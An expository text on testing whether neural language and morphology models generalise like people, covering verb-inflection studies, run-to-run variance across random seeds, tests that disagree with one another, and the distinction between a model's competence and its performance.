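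An invented example shows a weakness of this measure. The figures are the probabilities of the regular past tense.

| Verb | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Second | 85% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Third | 70% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fourth | 50% | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Network A has a ρ of 1 and network B a ρ of −1, yet both would give the regular form almost every time, and neither comes close to people's 50% on the fourth verb. A tester should therefore report the percentages as well as the correlation.

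The human figures are also uncertain. If half of all speakers would say "scrode", the share in a sample of 24 people will typically be off by about ten percentage points, so even a perfect model of English speakers would not reach a ρ of 1. Splitting the participants into two groups and correlating their answers gives a rough idea of how high a model could score.

### A single network that seemed to match people

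In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) argued that modern networks had overcome most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Their network has an encoder that reads a verb one sound at a time, and a decoder that then writes the past tense one sound at a time, looking back at the input at each step.

The network got 98.9% of held-out regular verbs right and produced no blends of regular and irregular forms, such as "ated" for "eat". It also got five held-out irregular verbs right, although three of them were irregular verbs from the training set with a prefix added, such as "retell".

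Kirov and Cotterell compared their network's probabilities for Albright and Hayes's made-up verbs with the answers of 24 people. The correlation was 0.48 for 58 regular forms and 0.45 for 74 irregular ones. Albright and Hayes's rule program scored 0.35 and 0.36. Kirov and Cotterell called their network's performance "accurate and substantially human-like".

The lead over the rule program is fairly uncertain. With 58 forms, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.48 runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.66. The comparison also used only one trained network.

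### The same network with different random seeds

Corkery and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same design, ten on each of two versions of the verb list. Within each group of ten, the networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. All 20 got more than 99% of their training verbs right, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's network was probably not typical, because its correlation of 0.48 for regular forms is near the top of the range and its 0.45 for irregular forms is above all 20.

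Corkery and colleagues suspected that the correlation measure might be causing the instability. As in the invented example above, the networks usually gave more than 98% of the probability to one form, so tiny differences could change the order of the verbs. Corkery and colleagues therefore also measured the share of verbs for which all of Albright and Hayes's suggested past tenses were among the network's five most likely answers. This varied too, from 29% to 47%. The networks mostly agreed on the most likely form of each verb but rarely on the second most likely.

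The variation would matter less if each network represented one person, since people also differ and Albright and Hayes had pooled many people's answers. Corkery and colleagues therefore trained 50 networks and drew 100 answers per verb from each. The table gives the correlations with people.

| Human data | Rule program | Single networks, average of ten | 50 networks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, regular forms | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
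| Production, irregular forms | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ratings, regular forms | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Ratings, irregular forms | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Pooling the networks' answers removed most of the implausible ones. For the made-up verb *nold*, single networks often ranked a form like "neelded" above more sensible ones, but the odd form varied from network to network, so each became rare in the pooled answers. The pooled networks also gave more irregular forms for verbs that resemble real irregular ones, as people do.

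But pooling cannot remove errors that the networks share. The networks' top answer was an irregular form for four verbs, while people's was irregular for only one, *chind*. People left *chind* unchanged, but the networks changed it to "chound". For irregular forms, the pooled answers matched people's answers less well than a typical single network's did.

Treating networks as people is also a loose comparison, because the networks all learned from the same list of verbs, while no two people have heard the same English.

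Stopping training after ten passes through the verb list instead of 100 improved the match, raising the average correlations to 0.47 and 0.50. But these networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, so they were poor models of adult speakers. A tester who chose the stopping point by correlation alone would have missed this.

### Other designs and settings

Later networks sometimes did better. Wiemerslage and colleagues compared five designs, training each with ten random seeds and averaging the ten networks' probabilities. Their transformer correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for both regular and irregular forms. The rule program scored 0.50 for regular forms and 0.49 for irregular ones, and Kirov and Cotterell's design scored 0.16 and 0.46.

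Across all the network designs and the English and German endings they tested, Wiemerslage and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy on real words and agreement with people on made-up ones (a correlation of −0.17). So a high score on held-out real words can't replace a comparison with people.

A model's score depends on its settings as well as its design. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) trained transformers with dozens of combinations of verb lists, labels and other options. The models' correlation with people's production of regular forms ranged from −0.19 to 0.70. With that many attempts, the best result will look good partly by chance, so a tester should choose the settings on one set of made-up verbs and report the score on another.

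Even the two best-matching set-ups were more rigid than people. People produced some irregular forms for every verb except *nace*. One set-up gave only regular forms for 27 of the 58 verbs, and the other for 36.

### Telling a lucky run from a better one

Scores can vary much more from run to run on an out-of-distribution test than on an ordinary one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the training examples.

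On ordinary test items, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Another test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so someone who trained the model only once could have reported almost any score in that range.

One way to check whether a run's high score was luck is to split the test items in half, pick the best runs on the first half and score them on the second. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes this check for networks that averaged 94.42%, with some seeds above 95%. Seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of only 3.1%, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026),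 so the "best" networks had mostly been lucky with the particular items.

Some runs generalise better than others. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five runs each of several models that judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most runs did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, but one or two did much worse on all three. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples.

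The rarer success is, the more runs a tester needs. McCoy, Min and Linzen cite an experiment with 5,000 networks in which most failed to combine familiar parts in new ways but a few did it well. If one run in ten succeeds, five runs will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. A single success shows that a design can learn the pattern, but a tester needs the share of successful runs to judge how reliably it does.

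Testers can't retrain a large commercial model with a new seed. They can vary the prompt and collect several answers to each item, but this measures how stable one trained model's answers are, not whether a model from another training run would have learned the same thing.

### Spanish verbs with two stems

A model can also score higher than people and still generalise differently. In Spanish, *poner* (to put) has the stem pong- in *pongo* ("I put") and in all six forms of the present subjunctive, which is used for wishes and doubts, among other things. The other five present-tense forms use pon-, as in *pones* ("you put"). Linguists call this an L-shaped pattern because the pong- forms make an L in a verb table. No obvious feature of sound or meaning explains why "I put" shares a stem with the subjunctive.

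*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) tested whether five transformer designs could learn this pattern. The models received two forms of a verb, each with a grammatical tag, and had to produce a third form. Two designs numbered the tags by their position in the input. The other three gave every tag the same position, so tag order could not matter. Each design had 12 training runs at each of three proportions of L-shaped verbs. No lemma appeared in both the training and test data.

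In the 10% condition, the closest to real Spanish, the three designs with unnumbered tags chose the right stem for 68% to 75% of the forms of L-shaped verbs. The other two scored 57% and 40%. A model that always used the plain stem would get five of the 12 forms right, or 42%, so four designs seem to have learned at least part of the pattern. The evidence is limited because each test set had only about seven L-shaped verbs.

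Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues rely more on another measure, which seems too generous. They took the stem accuracy for each of the 12 forms across all test verbs, subtracted it from 1 for the five forms outside the pattern, and had a program sort the 12 scores into two groups. Four of the five designs produced exactly the L-shaped grouping. But a model that always used the plain stem would have produced it too, because it would get about 90% of the stems right in the seven L-shaped forms and 100% in the other five, giving scores of about 0.9 and 0.

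The models were then tested on 15 made-up verbs from a 2015 experiment with 107 native speakers. Each verb had two stems, such as bus- and but-. The table shows how often people and models chose the stem that fits the L-shaped pattern. L-shaped verbs made up 10% of the verbs these models were trained on.

| | "I" form, ordinary present | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 27% to 29% |
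| Three designs with unnumbered tags | 0% to 4% | 79% to 88% |
| Two designs with numbered tags | 47% to 50% | 47% to 50% |

Every design scored higher overall than people (43% to 49%, compared with 33%), but none showed people's preference for the "I" form. The designs that did best on real verbs extended the stem across the subjunctive but almost never to "I", although the pattern is unusual because it includes "I". Training on more L-shaped verbs did not help, and scores on made-up verbs fell.

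The models may have failed simply because they had to handle an unfamiliar sound change as well as an unfamiliar verb. Spanish has no verbs that alternate between sounds like s and t in this way. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge this. Testing made-up verbs with a change that Spanish does use, like pon- and pong-, would separate the two difficulties.

The right answer is also debatable. People followed the L-shaped pattern only a third of the time, and the researchers who ran the 2015 experiment took their results as evidence that speakers do not mentally represent the pattern at all. The experiment is good evidence that these models and people respond differently, but much weaker evidence that people have learned an abstract pattern that the models lack.

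### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

A model that does well on one out-of-distribution test might just suit that test. A second test is not enough if both scores rise only because the model has got better at the task overall. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this overall improvement.

They trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on as few as 32 and at most 128 examples of natural language inference. At several points during training, they measured accuracy on an ordinary test and on seven out-of-distribution tests. For each of the seven, they fitted a curve f that predicts the score from the ordinary score at the same point, and kept the part that the curve did not predict:

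e = out-of-distribution score − f(ordinary score)

They then correlated these remainders between pairs of tests. The invented example below shows why this matters, with the predicted scores in brackets.

| Point in training | Ordinary test | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% (50%) | 48% (50%) |
| 2 | 70% | 53% (55%) | 62% (60%) |
| 3 | 80% | 58% (60%) | 72% (70%) |
| 4 | 90% | 67% (65%) | 78% (80%) |

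The scores on tests A and B have a correlation of 0.87 because both rise during training. Subtracting this rise leaves +2, −2, −2 and +2 for test A and −2, +2, +2 and −2 for test B. The correlation between these remainders is −1, so whenever the model does better than expected on one test, it does worse than expected on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general trend in the real data. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models did not show more agreement between tests. The plain scores also varied a lot between tests. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, a similar dataset, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. It scored higher than the largest OLMo2 model on SciTail (76.8% against 60.7%) but lower on PAWS (49.7% against 69.6%).

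The plain scores are stronger evidence than the correlations for using several tests. OPT's scores on some tests stayed within a few points of chance, so there may have been little but noise left to correlate. The method also shows only whether unexpected gains during training occur together, while someone choosing between two finished models also cares about gains from being better at the task overall. The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion weights, and the researchers could not establish whether the models had seen the test items in pretraining.

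Its practical conclusion still seems right. A claim that a model "generalises" needs several tests that differ from the training data in different ways, with a separate score for each. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that tests of new combinations rank models differently.

### When a failure does not show a missing ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. For example, a student who knows the material may still fail an exam because of nerves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply it unevenly, because they readily doubt a model's successes but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability.

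A model may fail a test because the test requires something beyond the ability being measured. Researchers can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank in which comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can follow a pattern without being able to answer questions about it, as Kim and Lee found with "a" and "an".

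People and models may also take a test under different conditions. In one experiment on verb agreement in nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The examples might have taught the models something new, so a stricter control would use examples that explain the task without containing any nested sentences.

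A model may also have too little computation to produce an answer, or a second process may interfere with the right one. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition while its memorised answers still lowered its test score. Researchers found this by examining the network's internals, which gave them evidence of the ability independent of the score.

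*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the ability. This is reasonable, but someone defending a model can nearly always think of some obstacle that would explain its failure, so the explanation needs independent evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point and notes that researchers rarely provide such evidence even when they explain people's failures.

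A fair rule is that anyone who blames a low score on an obstacle should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the score recovers. Removing it must not make the task easier in other ways, which was the problem with letting GPT-4 use code on shuffled alphabets. If the score stays low, the failure should count against the model. The same rule should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers often dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

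The argument also matters less to someone deciding whether to use a model, because users can't benefit from an ability that never appears under the conditions in which the model will be used.

### Checking the other explanations

The table lists common reasons why a test result can mislead. A model may succeed on near items by piecing together answers from similar items in its training data. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this "approximate retrieval", a term it borrows from Subbarao Kambhampati.

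| Result | Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Leakage | Search the training data for the items and answers, or write new items of equal difficulty | The model does worse on the new items, but people do not |
| Success | Near items | Plot accuracy against similarity, and run a program that copies the nearest training item | Accuracy falls with distance, or the copying program does about as well |
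| Success | Lucky seed | Train the model many times, then score the best runs on items not used to choose them | Most runs fail, or the best runs lose their lead |
| Failure | Output format | Compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and ask for the answer in another format | The model favours the right answer in one of these checks |
| Failure | How the tokenizer splits the word | Ask the model to copy the word, and try words that split differently | The model can't copy the word, or succeeds when the split changes |
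| Failure | Unfamiliar task | Test familiar items in the same format, and give people and the model the same instructions and practice | The model also fails on familiar items, or recovers after practice that does not reveal the pattern |
| Failure | Ill-defined right answer | Collect answers from at least 20 people and measure how far they agree | People disagree, or many give the model's answer |
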